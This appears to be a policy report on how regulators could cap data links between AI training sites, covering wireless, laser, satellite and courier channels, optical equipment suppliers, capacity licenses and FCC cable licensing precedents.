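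Fog, trees and flocks of starlings can interrupt the beam, according to Mobile Europe. Taara has a version for carriers that switches automatically to a backup connection, which Salivio (2026) says gives 99.999% uptime in *Taara unveils Lightbridge Pro for carrier-grade links*. A low-communication training run could probably manage without the backup. At 20 Gbit/s, the 4 Tbit that each site sends every 1,000 seconds would take 200 seconds, so the link could be down for most of each round. An hour of fog would add 360 local steps to the usual 100, for a total of 460. Some published runs have used 500, but with much smaller models.

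In theory, 64 Taara Beams in parallel could carry 1.6 Tbit/s over 10 km. The installation would look odd and be unreliable, but a developer could benefit from far fewer links. If a law capped fiber between two sites 20 km apart at 80 Gbit/s but left other links uncapped, four Lightbridge links would double the bandwidth to 160 Gbit/s. With batches ten times the ordinary size, the two sites could train synchronously about twice as fast as one site.

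Lasers would also be harder to police than radio. They don't need spectrum licenses, so a regulator has no license records to check, and their beams are narrow and invisible. Inspectors would have to look for the terminals on roofs and poles, or for the cables that connect them to the site network.

### Satellite networks

Satellites remove the distance limit. SpaceX's Starlink has more than 9,000 active satellites. According to Starlink's *Progress 2025*, each V2 Mini satellite has three laser links that pass data between satellites. Ordinary customers typically upload at just over 30 Mbit/s, so a site would need about 130 dishes to send 4 Gbit/s, or about 23 with Covenant-72B's compression, which lowers the requirement to 0.7 Gbit/s.

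Starlink also sells a larger connection, the Community Gateway, which carries 10 Gbit/s in each direction. Operators can combine gateways, as two companies did in Utqiagvik, Alaska, to get up to 20 Gbit/s each way, according to Converge Digest's *Starlink Bonded Gateways Add 20 Gbps to Quintillion Network in Arctic* (2026). The Alaskan carrier GCI (2026) says the lasers between satellites make multi-gigabit service possible far from any Starlink ground station.

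The low-communication run would fit on one gateway at each site. Starlink lists prices from $75,000 per Gbit/s per month, plus $1.25 million upfront. Buying 4 Gbit/s at both sites for 90 days would cost about $4.3 million, far less than the price of 200,000 accelerators. The delay, which Starlink puts at under 90 milliseconds, hardly matters when the sites exchange updates every 1,000 seconds.

Today's Starlink network is too slow for synchronous training. The V2 Mini satellites that SpaceX launched in 2025 added about 90 Gbit/s of capacity each, so one run at 1.6 Tbit/s would use the full capacity of about 18 of them. The next generation, V3, will have six 400 Gbit/s lasers and 1.2 Tbit/s of radio capacity to ground stations, according to Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026). Even if a single customer could rent a whole V3 satellite, its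 radio link would be too slow. It would also have too few lasers, since relaying 1.6 Tbit/s takes eight, four toward each site.

Blue Origin (2026), the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, has announced TeraWave, a network that would offer datacenters and other large customers up to 144 Gbit/s by radio, and up to 6 Tbit/s through lasers aimed at 128 satellites in higher orbits. Deployment is due to begin in late 2027. The radio speed is above the cautious 80 Gbit/s threshold, and the laser speed is nearly four times the synchronous minimum. The laser speed is also 30 times the 200 Gbit/s record for a laser link between low orbit and the ground, which a NASA mission set in 2023. Saha, in *Blue Origin steps into the spotlight with a 6 Tbps space network*, reports doubts about the constellation's arithmetic.

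Satellite traffic can't be seen from the roadside, but very few companies carry it. Speedcast's *Starlink Community Gateway* says the service is available only where Starlink holds a license, and that each bonded gateway gets dedicated radio spectrum. A regulator with authority over the operator could ask it for a list of its large customers.

### Google's computing cluster in orbit

Satellites could also hold the accelerators themselves. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) studies a cluster of 81 solar-powered satellites carrying Google's TPUs. The satellites would fly about 650 km up, within 1 km of the cluster's center, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Each laser link between them would carry about 10 Tbit/s.

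The satellites fly so close together because a laser beam spreads out, so the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. At 5,000 km, a 5-watt beam from a 10 cm telescope covers a spot at least 95 meters in radius, and the receiver collects at most 1.6 microwatts. Today's commercial laser links between satellites receive around that much power and carry 1 to 100 Gbit/s. The Google design sends 24 wavelengths, each at 400 Gbit/s, and needs to receive about 240 microwatts, which by the study's estimate is possible up to about 300 km. At a few hundred meters, the same telescope area can hold 16 smaller beams, each with its own set of wavelengths.

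So far Google has tested 800 Gbit/s in each direction over a short path on a laboratory bench. It plans to launch two prototype satellites with the satellite company Planet by early 2027, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launch prices could fall from $3,600 to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. The launch cost per unit of power would then be roughly comparable to the cost of electricity for datacenters on Earth.

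Two clusters in orbit could use these links to train one model, though the links would not help two sites on the ground, since the fast part of the network is in space. Even if the 10 Tbit/s covers both directions, each direction would get about 5 Tbit/s, three times the synchronous minimum, over distances of up to 300 km. A law that capped only fiber and treated every satellite as a separate site would let an owner build a cluster of any size.

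### Carrying the data by road

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered a truck called Snowmobile that held 100 petabytes. It retired the truck in April 2024, according to Open Exam Prep's *AWS Snow Family*. A truck delivering that load in ten hours would average about 22 Tbit/s, 14 times what synchronous training needs.

Copying the data takes longer than driving. StorageReview's *245TB KIOXIA LC9 SSD Sets New SSD Density Record* describes a drive that writes at up to 3 gigabytes per second and reads at up to 12. About 407 of these drives would hold 100 petabytes. Filling them in parallel would take nearly 23 hours, and reading them at the other end almost 6. Copying and the ten-hour trip together bring the average rate down to about 5.8 Tbit/s, which is still more than enough.

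Synchronous training can't use bulk delivery, however, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous exchange produced. A site can't compute a day's worth of gradients in advance and send them together, so the truck would carry only one gradient of the trillion-parameter model per trip, although it has room for 50,000.

Even a four-hour trip spans 1,440 ten-second steps, and the sites would have to train alone for at least that long between exchanges. That is 60 times the 24 local steps in Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* and nearly three times the 500 in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limiter experiment. Epoch AI notes that the original DiLoCo work also went up to 500 steps with only a small loss. Longer gaps reduce quality, so the obstacle is delay rather than capacity. An uncompressed update is only 2 terabytes, and sending one every four hours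 averages 1.1 Gbit/s.

The obstacle is smaller for sites that are close together. A van averaging 80 km/h covers 100 km in 75 minutes, or 450 steps, and copying the update onto a single drive and off again adds about 80 more. OpenDiLoCo's groups trained alone for 67 minutes at a time, so a courier could almost have delivered their updates in time, but their model was about a thousandth of the size. In the mixture-of-experts example, where a step takes 0.35 seconds, 75 minutes is about 13,000 steps.

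Developers already ship data on hard drives for jobs that can wait. In March 2025 four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, report that the company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. The engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, and later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters. If the journey took a day, the drives averaged about 7.4 Gbit/s. That is more bandwidth than the low-communication run needs, but the data would arrive 8,640 training steps after it was sent.

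According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, and that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian rules. The case concerned export controls on chips, but it shows how little a regulator knows about a shipment. A fiber cap would not stop a developer from shipping training data or a finished model, or from delivering a new model to a sample-generating site every few hours.

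### Naming fiber or covering every channel

A single radio, laser or gateway link can carry the low-communication run, while synchronous training would need dozens of them:

| Channel | Rate of one link, each way | Reach of one link | Links needed for 1.6 Tbit/s | Where a regulator could look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millimeter-wave radio | 20 Gbit/s after Ericsson's upgrade | 3.5 to 7 km | 80 | License records, dishes on towers |
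| Microwave radio | 10 Gbit/s | Over 10 km | 160 | License records, dishes on towers |
| Ground laser | 20 to 25 Gbit/s | 10 to 20 km | 64 to 80 | Roofs, poles and site cabling |
| Starlink gateway | 10 to 20 Gbit/s | Wherever Starlink holds a license | 80 to 160 | The operator's customer records |
| Drives carried by road | Limited by delay | Any distance | None would be enough | Vehicles and bags at the site gate |

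A cap that covers only fiber is easier to evade at lower thresholds. If the cap is meant only to stop synchronous training with ordinary batches, leaving out wireless links would weaken it little for now, because two sites need more than 800 Gbit/s to benefit from training together this way, and no wireless service on sale comes close to that over long distances. At a threshold of 80 Gbit/s, a few laser links between nearby sites would be enough to get around a fiber-only rule. At a threshold low enough to restrict low-communication training, a single rooftop link would be enough.

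The safer choice is to cap the total data rate of all communications equipment at a site, whatever medium it uses. The bandwidth test in MIRI's treaty draft already works this way, since it never mentions fiber. The regulator could count each radio or laser at its highest rated speed, as it would a transponder. A cap of 80 Gbit/s would restrict owners little, since a large AI site has few reasons to use wireless links except as a backup. A much lower cap would need an exemption for devices like staff phones and security radios. The exemption could perhaps cover any device below a set speed, with a ceiling on their total data rate.

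Storage drives need their own rule because converting shipments into a data rate gives strange results. One full 245-terabyte drive leaving a site each day averages about 23 Gbit/s. That is under an 80 Gbit/s cap but more than 140 times a 160 Mbit/s limit, even if the drive holds only an ordinary backup.

Logging the drives that enter and leave each site would be more practical. AWS runs Data Transfer Terminals, rooms where customers plug in their own drives and upload over connections of 100 to 400 Gbit/s. There were ten locations as of February (AWS, 2026). According to AWS, security staff there record the serial number of every server and drive on the way in and check them on the way out. Inspectors could ask AI sites to keep the same records, then look for drives that travel between two sites every hour or two.

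## Optical equipment makers as a point of control

A regulator could work through the few companies that make equipment for long-haul fiber links, whose biggest customers include the cloud companies that own large AI sites. These manufacturers could report their sales, register each device, check who is buying, or sell transponders that reach full speed only under a license. Several already sell speed by license for commercial reasons. Inspectors would still have to visit every site to find rooftop lasers or drives carried by courier.

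### From the signal processor to the line system

A coherent transponder combines a digital signal processor (DSP) with optical components. The DSP is a chip that prepares outgoing data, decodes incoming signals and corrects the distortion that the fiber adds. The optical components include a laser and a modulator, which imprints the data on the laser's light. Manufacturers build these parts into large units for the most demanding routes, or into pluggable modules that fit straight into a router. Many pluggable modules follow the ZR design or the longer-reach ZR+ design. The line system connects the transponders and consists of multiplexers, amplifiers and the equipment that controls them.

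Only a handful of companies design coherent DSPs. Ciena, Nokia and Huawei develop their own for long-distance equipment, according to Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm. Cisco gets its DSPs from its subsidiary Acacia, and the American chip company Marvell sells both DSPs and finished modules. Infinera also designed its own until Nokia acquired it in February 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Dell’Oro* (2025). Acacia and Marvell dominated at 400 Gbit/s, but Cignal AI expects much more competition at 800 Gbit/s, where Ciena and Nokia are determined to win customers. New companies are unlikely to enter the market soon, because each faster generation needs a more complex chip and newer manufacturing technology.

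Concentration is harder to judge for lasers and modulators because some companies make them only for their own products. Infinera made its optical chips at its own American factory, according to its 2024 annual report, available on CapEdge. The chips use indium phosphide, a semiconductor that can emit light. Two other American companies, Lumentum and Coherent Corp., sell lasers and other optical parts to outside manufacturers.

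The market for complete systems is easier to measure. Signal Integrity Journal, citing the research firm Dell'Oro, reports that Huawei, Ciena, Nokia and ZTE together took more than 80% of revenue in the year to March 2026. TelecomTV's *Optical transport equipment market up 15% year on year in 2Q 2026* reports that by June, Cisco had replaced ZTE in Dell'Oro's top four and Chinese spending on this equipment was falling steeply.

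| Stage | Leading companies | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent DSPs | Acacia (Cisco), Marvell, Ciena, Nokia, Huawei | Very: two dominated at 400 Gbit/s, and at least four compete at 800 Gbit/s |
| Lasers and modulators | Lumentum, Coherent Corp., Nokia's former Infinera factory | Unclear, because much production is in-house |
| ZR and ZR+ modules | Marvell, Cisco (Acacia) | High, but more companies are entering |
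| Complete systems | Huawei, Ciena, Nokia, ZTE, Cisco | High: four companies had over 80% of revenue |
| Line systems sold separately | Ciena, Nokia | High: these two lead |
| Equipment for links between datacenters | Ciena, Nokia, Cisco | High, with much of the revenue in North America |

The United States would need to regulate fewer companies than the table lists, because Huawei and ZTE cannot sell new telecom equipment there. Rules for Ciena, Nokia, Cisco and Marvell would probably cover most new coherent equipment at American AI sites.

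Press reports often say that Chinese companies make about two thirds of the world's optical transceivers, but that figure mostly reflects the cheaper modules that connect machines inside a datacenter, which a link cap would not need to cover. One Chinese company, Innolight, has about 27% of the datacenter transceiver market, according to *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The datacenter and long-haul markets may be starting to overlap, though, because the same article says that American cloud companies are working with Chinese manufacturers on "coherent lite", a simpler form of coherent optics suited to shorter links.

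### Sales reports, serial numbers and customer checks

The least demanding rule would require manufacturers to report their sales to operators of AI sites. Such reports would reveal very large projects. Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt training run needs about 345,000 transponders at 800 Gbit/s, whereas Cignal AI expected manufacturers to ship a little over 200,000 pluggable modules of that speed in all of 2026. Even if the sites spread each exchange over the full training step, they would still need about 13,000 transponders.

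The two-site example would be very hard to spot in sales reports. A 1.6 Tbit/s link takes only four 800 Gbit/s modules, two at each end, and a cloud company might order thousands for ordinary use. The reports also show who bought a module but not where it went.

A registry of serial numbers would fill part of that gap. The manufacturer would record each device and its buyer, and the operator would declare which devices it had installed at each AI site and what they connected to. Inspectors could compare the declarations with the equipment in the racks, and would ask the operator to account for any device it had bought but not declared. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires a similar register for AI chips.

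Some of the records already exist. Cisco's optical devices carry unique identifiers and register with the company, according to Cisco's *Smart Licensing*. But a registry can quickly become outdated, because a technician can move a pluggable module by hand in minutes. Unannounced inspections would therefore matter more for these modules than for large built-in transponders.

Know-your-customer checks, like those banks carry out, would require the seller to learn who will use the equipment and which two places it will connect. These checks are simplest for direct sales to hyperscalers, which, according to Fierce Network's *Dell'Oro*, buy most of the transponders, ZR modules and line systems sold as separate components. Dell'Oro expects newer GPU cloud companies to buy more too, so sellers would have to check more customers, some with short histories.

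Manufacturers also sell through resellers, who would have to make the same checks. Manufacturers can impose such duties by contract. For example, Infinera's *End User Instant Bandwidth Program Terms* (2017) required resellers to impose certain conditions on the final customer and to accept audits. Secondhand equipment would be harder to track, since neither the original manufacturer nor its reseller has to be involved in the sale.

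### Capacity that runs under a license

Infinera sold a product called Instant Bandwidth, the closest commercial precedent for controlling a link's speed after sale. A customer could install equipment able to carry 500 Gbit/s, start with 100 Gbit/s, and buy the rest in steps of 100 Gbit/s. Each license had its own serial number, and the customer had to activate it on the device before using the added capacity.

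Infinera sold permanent licenses and, on some models, monthly ones. A monthly license cost a tenth of the permanent price, with a two-month minimum. The company could audit a customer's network on 30 days' notice by examining the network management software's database. After repeated violations, it could bill the customer for all the remaining capacity on the link.

Customers accepted these conditions because they could pay for capacity as they needed it. By 2017, more than 70 of Infinera's customers used Instant Bandwidth, including 60% of those connecting datacenters, according to ACG Research's *Infinera Instant Network Market Impact* (2017). Nokia still markets it. Ciena sells capacity in the same steps. The reseller CDW charges about $14,700 for 100 Gbit/s on a Ciena system for linking datacenters (CDW's *Ciena Waveserver AI Terrestrial*) and about $19,000 on Ciena's 6500 platform (CDW's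 *Ciena WaveLogic Ai*). At the lower price, licenses for 1.6 Tbit/s at both ends would cost under $500,000, which would not discourage anyone from pooling two large sites. The licenses are useful as a control because someone other than the site's owner has to approve the capacity.

Licensing could also keep an idle backup route from counting against a cap on lit capacity. Infinera let customers move licenses between links, and ACG Research described how a company could shift capacity to a second route when the first failed. An owner under a link cap could therefore equip two routes but license only one at a time. The regulator would have to restrict these moves to approved routes, or an owner could move licenses from its whole network to one pair of AI sites.

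Cisco's licenses for the NCS 1002, an optical device for linking datacenters, are weaker. The device notifies a customer who exceeds the license but does not block the extra capacity, which Cisco presents as a benefit. Customers can buy licenses for 200 or 250 Gbit/s per section of the device. The device renews its authorization every 30 days by contacting Cisco's servers, directly or through a local server, and the authorization expires after 90 days without contact. Cisco also sells a more expensive version that needs no separate licenses.

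Cisco has a similar policy for a newer model. Cisco's *Resolving "SIA Grace Period Expired" Alarm using Smart Licensing Configuration* explains that after more than 90 days out of compliance, the device refuses software upgrades but otherwise works normally. A 90-day training run would finish before that penalty took effect.

A regulator's license would have to limit the device itself. If licenses expired after 30 days, a 90-day run would need two renewals, and the regulator could refuse either one. An expired license should probably reduce the link to a low speed instead of cutting it off, so that a clerical error would not isolate a datacenter. Instant Bandwidth already provides such a minimum, since every link includes some capacity without an extra license.

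That floor is 100 Gbit/s, which is above the cautious 80 Gbit/s threshold and 25 times what the low-communication run needs. Existing licenses would therefore work for a cap just below 800 Gbit/s, which stops two sites from gaining from ordinary synchronous training together. A stricter cap would need licenses in finer steps or a separate rate limiter.

The owner also controls the building and could tamper with the software. Infinera's audits relied partly on a database that the reseller could submit itself, which is as open to tampering as the readings in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. A better design would put the check inside the DSP, which would run above the base rate only with a valid digital signature from the regulator. This would also work for pluggable modules. Hyperscalers increasingly put ZR modules straight into routers, according to Converge Digest, so a license enforced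 by the maker of a separate transponder system would not cover them. None of the commercial licenses described here works this way, and chip designers would probably need a new product generation to add the check.

A license that someone can revoke remotely also creates a security risk. Pillsbury, an American law firm, reports that the FCC restricted Chinese components partly because remote signals could activate dormant code in them. A licensing server that can slow links across the country would be an obvious target for hackers, and foreign customers might see it as a way for the US to shut off their equipment. Renewing licenses from a server or physical key at each site would reduce the risk, as would requiring licenses only for links between AI sites.

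### Shared equipment, old stock and several suppliers

Telephone companies and ordinary cloud services use the same transponders as AI sites. Cloud companies accounted for 34% of optical transport revenue in the second quarter of 2026, by Dell'Oro's count, so rules for every transponder would mostly burden companies that have nothing to do with a pooled run. A regulator could instead apply the rules to any equipment that terminates a link at an AI site, whoever owns it. If the rules covered only equipment owned by the site's operator, a telecom carrier could buy unrestricted transponders and sell the site a fast wavelength.

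Equipment already installed is harder to control. By March 2026, Acacia alone had shipped 750,000 ports at 400 Gbit/s, according to Acacia (2026). A 1.6 Tbit/s link needs eight of them, four at each end, so that stock could equip almost 94,000 such links. Rules for new sales would not cover any of these modules. Operators of AI sites would have to declare their existing equipment to the regulator, and inspectors would have to check the declarations.

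Manufacturers might be able to add licensing to some older devices through a software update. Infinera's terms required customers to install new versions of its management software. But an owner could refuse the update and keep using the device as before. Cisco's usual penalty, withholding future updates, would do little to deter that owner.

Stockpiling may be less of a danger for now because equipment is scarce. Ciena had $7.7 billion of unfilled orders in June 2026, nearly five times its latest quarterly revenue, according to 鲍's *Ciena电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. Its executives said customers were installing equipment immediately, not filling warehouses as some had during the pandemic. Dell'Oro expected supply to be the main limit on faster growth in 2026, according to TelecomLead's *AI Data Center Boom to Push Optical Transport Market Above $18 bn*. If a government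 announced a licensing rule a year ahead, buyers would have a strong reason to order early, though they might wait months for delivery. The rule would have to state whether it covered equipment ordered but not yet received.

Hyperscalers also spread their purchases across manufacturers. Cisco, Ciena and Nokia will share the early orders for Meta's 800 Gbit/s modules, according to Cignal AI. Each manufacturer would see only part of the capacity on a route, and a customer refused by one could turn to another. Mixing suppliers already mattered commercially to Infinera, whose terms barred customers from adding a competitor's equipment to a link before using up the capacity that Infinera had installed. To track the full capacity of a route, the regulator could have every manufacturer report to one registry and add up the total. The rules would have to apply to all manufacturers at the same time,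 since the only company selling license-limited modules would lose business to its rivals.

The main gap in these controls is Chinese suppliers. Huawei leads the world in revenue from optical systems and designs its own DSPs, so it could equip a long-haul link without Western transponders. American import rules keep most of that equipment out of the United States but not out of other countries. Under a treaty that included China, the Chinese government could hold Huawei and ZTE to the same rules. Without China's agreement, supplier rules would mainly restrain AI sites in the United States and in countries willing to refuse Chinese equipment.

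### Bans on Chinese equipment and export controls

American restrictions on Chinese network equipment began with government purchases. *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, traces how they spread. A 2018 law stopped federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and in 2019 the FCC barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on suppliers it considered untrustworthy. A 2020 law then required the FCC to keep the Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable national security risk. Congress also provided about $1.9 billion to help smaller carriers remove Huawei and ZTE equipment.

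Since 2022 the FCC has refused to authorize new telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. This is in effect a market ban, because almost every electronic product needs FCC authorization, even if it emits radio waves only by accident. In June 2026 the agency banned imports of more Chinese networking equipment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026).

Under a further rule that took effect on October 13, 2026, the FCC refuses to authorize devices that contain "logic-bearing" hardware from a listed company if that company could not have obtained approval for the whole device. According to BTW Media, the rule can cover chips and optical transceivers but not screws and other inert parts. The FCC could therefore refuse to approve a foreign-made module with a Huawei DSP even if another company assembled it. The rule generally leaves earlier authorizations in place,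 and it exempts applications filed before the deadline.

*Covered List Roundup*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC has already enforced its component ban, barring two products in October because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Wiley also warns manufacturers that there is no central list of companies whose components trigger the ban. A serial-number registry that traced each DSP as well as each finished module would face a similar difficulty.

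Most Chinese transceiver makers remain outside these rules. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on importing new Chinese transceiver models. The research firm Counterpoint warned that such a ban would raise costs for Amazon, Microsoft and other American hyperscalers and leave their AI accelerators idle more of the time (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). The final rule published in September did not cover Chinese transceivers (권, 2026, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*; Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). Innolight and the other leading Chinese module makers are not on the Covered List.

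The FCC's Covered List would be an awkward legal basis for a link cap. The FCC can add equipment or services only after Congress or a security agency finds that they pose a national security risk. The finding is about whether the equipment could harm its user, for example by exposing or redirecting traffic. A Ciena transponder that works as intended poses no such risk, even if its owner uses it to pool the computing power of two AI sites. Lawmakers could borrow the method of refusing authorization to devices without a required feature, but they would need a different justification.

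Export controls can restrict sales to equipment makers. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, and ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and accept outside compliance monitors. In 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to sell Huawei goods covered by American export rules. Both measures depended on who the buyer was, whereas the tightest controls on AI chips also depend on how fast the chip is.

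A government could set a similar performance limit for transponders, and manufacturers have some of the tools to apply it. For example, when a customer registers a Cisco optical device, a setting determines whether the device may use export-controlled functions.

The United States would have leverage over foreign module makers because many of the DSPs in Chinese modules come from the American companies Marvell and Broadcom. But China has an advantage in the supply of indium phosphide, which American manufacturers need for their lasers and which 华尔街见闻 describes as a counterweight to American restrictions. If the United States withheld DSPs to enforce a link cap abroad, China could respond by withholding indium phosphide.

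## Telecom licensing, cable reviews and chip rules as precedents

Controls on manufacturers apply when a transponder is sold, but a link cap also has to bind the company that uses the transponder on a particular route. American law already regulates the owners of undersea cables, who need a license, must report how much capacity they hold and may face a security review. It has no similar system for private fiber on land, where most links between AI sites run. The closest precedent for limiting a data rate is a US export rule that, for about a year from October 2022, restricted sales of AI chips to China partly according to how fast the chips could exchange data.

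### The cable license and Team Telecom

The U.S. Cable Landing License Act of 1921 bars anyone from landing or operating a submarine cable without a written license from the president. It covers cables to foreign countries and between parts of the United States. A 1954 executive order passed the licensing power to the FCC, which still needs the State Department's approval to grant or revoke a license.

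Applicants are mainly the companies that control a landing station, where the cable comes ashore, and those that own at least 5% of the cable and use its American end. They must describe the route, the equipment and the owners. The government may refuse or revoke a license, after notice and a hearing, if doing so would promote national security, protect American interests or help secure landing rights abroad. A court can order the owner of an unlicensed cable to stop using it or remove it. Anyone who knowingly breaks the law risks a year in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. That fine is negligible for the owner of a large AI site, so the threat of losing the cable matters much more.

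The FCC has long sent applications that raise security questions to a group of government departments called Team Telecom. The White House's *Executive Order on Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* made it a formal committee in April 2020. The attorney general chairs it, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security are the other permanent members. The director of national intelligence writes a threat assessment for each case. The committee has 120 days for its first review, starting when the chair accepts the applicant's answers as complete, and 90 more if standard conditions can't deal with the risk.

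The committee then advises the FCC to grant the license, refuse it or grant it with conditions, and monitors compliance with any conditions. It can also vote to reopen an existing license and recommend new conditions or revocation. Regulators enforcing a bandwidth cap would need a similar power, because they may have to tighten the limit as training methods improve.

Other parts of the process fit a link cap less well. The committee exists to assess the risks of foreign participation in American telecommunications, and a link between two American-owned AI sites may have no foreign participation. The two reviews can also take 210 days, which may be acceptable for a new cable but is far too slow for a transponder upgrade.

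### The Pacific Light cable

Pacific Light Cable Network shows how the review works and how it treats capacity. The cable was meant to connect the United States with Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Philippines. Its investors included Google, Facebook and Pacific Light Data, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Dr. Peng Group, China's fourth-largest telecom provider. It would have carried 120 Tbit/s, more than any other cable between the United States and Asia, according to Data Center Dynamics' *White House's Team Telecom recommends FCC block US-Hong Kong cable*.

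In June 2020 the committee advised the FCC to refuse the Hong Kong connection and allow the others if Google and Facebook signed security agreements. The Justice Department's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Deny Pacific Light Cable Network System's* Hong Kong connection cites China's efforts to collect Americans' personal data, Dr. Peng's ties to Chinese intelligence services, and the committee's worry that the cable would help make Hong Kong the region's main communications hub.

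Capacity was part of that last concern. The committee argued that a fast, high-capacity cable would encourage American traffic to pass through Hong Kong on its way to other parts of Asia, exposing it to Chinese collection. A smaller cable would presumably have attracted less traffic, but the committee recommended removing the landing point rather than reducing the data rate.

The applicants soon withdrew, and subsidiaries of Google and Facebook filed a new application without Hong Kong. In December 2021 Google and Meta (formerly Facebook) signed agreements with the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments. According to the Justice Department's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*, the companies agreed to assess the risks to sensitive data every year, seek more connection points in Asia and restrict Pacific Light Data's access to the system.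 None of the terms the department listed limits how much data they may send. The originally planned capacity of 120 Tbit/s was 75 times the minimum for synchronous training in the two-site example.

The case suggests that a regulator could write a capacity limit into an agreement with each company, since the companies accepted continuing duties in return for permission to operate. Temporary permits carry a risk, however. In April 2020, before the review ended, the FCC let Google operate the Taiwan connection commercially for six months. A developer with a six-month permit could complete a 90-day pooled run before the regulator decided.

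### Annual reports of cable capacity

In August 2025 the FCC adopted its first major revision of the submarine cable rules since 2001. Most of the revision, *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), concerns foreign control. By default, the FCC will refuse a license to a company controlled by a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia, or for a cable that lands in such a country. License holders may not make new capacity deals that would let an adversary-controlled company install or manage the equipment at the ends of a cable.

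The same rule improves the annual capacity reports, which matter more for a link cap. Besides the capacity in use, each company will have to report three figures:

| Figure | What it includes | What it would tell a link-cap regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Available capacity | Everything the equipment now on the cable can carry, lit or unlit | How much data the owner could send without buying equipment |
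| Planned capacity | What the owner intends to have two years after the reporting date, including upgrades | Whether faster transponders are coming |
| Design capacity | The theoretical maximum, whatever the equipment | How far later upgrades could take the same fiber |

Available capacity is close to the measure a cap on synchronous training needs, because it includes installed equipment that the owner has not switched on. The cable industry proposed a similar definition and told the FCC that the term was already in wide use. A regulator could therefore use the term for land routes without much argument over its meaning.

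Companies will also have to report whether they have bought, sold or leased a whole fiber pair or part of its spectrum, where it lands and who manages it. They won't have to report separately how much each pair or slice of spectrum carries. To cap links, a regulator would need that number and would need to know which datacenters the data travels between, as well as where the cable comes ashore.

Until 2025, the owners of a cable also filed a joint report on its total capacity. Microsoft and a cable industry association objected that this forced competitors to share sensitive figures with each other. The FCC abolished the joint report and will instead add up what each owner reports separately. The FCC can share an owner's confidential figures with Team Telecom and the State Department without first giving the owner a chance to object. Separate confidential reports would suit AI companies too,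 since the capacity between their sites could reveal how they plan to train their models.

A company can be fined or lose its license for false, late or incomplete reports. The FCC estimated that all the 2025 rules together would cost license holders at most $2.5 million a year. In February 2026, the FCC told companies that the new reporting duties were not yet in force.

These reports cover much less capacity than AI companies are planning on land. In December 2022 the 90 cable systems licensed by the FCC had a combined available capacity of a little over 5.3 Pbit/s, less than one 6 Pbit/s link in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. The FCC also collects the figures for a different purpose, to learn who holds capacity, and it presents the 2025 rules as a way to get more capacity built, partly for AI.

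### A license for whoever lights the fiber

On June 25, 2026, the FCC (2026) extended licensing to companies that own or operate submarine line terminal equipment, which includes the transponders at the ends of a cable. The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), the draft order published three weeks earlier, sets out a legal argument that would be useful for a link cap.

The 1921 law applies to anyone who "lands or operates" a cable. A dictionary from that year defines operating a machine as causing it to perform certain work. A cable cannot carry anything into a network on land until terminal equipment converts its light signals into electrical ones. The FCC concludes that whoever runs this equipment operates the cable, even if another company owns the fiber. It also cites a federal appeals court that accepted similar reasoning about carriers that activate dark fiber with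 their own equipment.

The FCC had a practical reason to make this argument. Under the older rules, a company that bought the right to use dark fiber could have the equivalent of its own cable into the United States without a license. Cable owners now often sell this right for 10 to 20 years, and the buyer installs its own transponders and runs its own network. Several buyers can share one fiber, each using part of the spectrum, and can resell what they don't need.

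A link cap faces the same problem on land, where a dark fiber lease doesn't determine the data rate. Making the transponder's operator responsible would solve it, but the FCC's version of this rule has gaps for this purpose. It covers a company that owns the equipment and leases it out, but not one that only owns the datacenter where the equipment is installed. It also appears to leave out a customer that buys a lit wavelength from a carrier. A developer could avoid a link cap written this way by letting a carrier own and run everything, so the cap would have to apply to the AI site as well.

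The new license is a blanket one that requires no individual approval. It covers all present and future equipment owners unless a ground such as foreign-adversary control disqualifies them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final order. In return, licensees must file the annual capacity reports and maintain a security plan.

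Even this was disputed. Anthropic and the Department of Homeland Security supported licensing, while Microsoft opposed it and suggested that equipment owners notify the FCC instead. INCOMPAS, a trade association for competing telecom and internet companies, had argued earlier that the FCC would exceed its legal powers if it required licenses from everyone who holds capacity, including datacenter owners. A regulator that tried to impose a link cap under the 1921 law could face the same objection in court.

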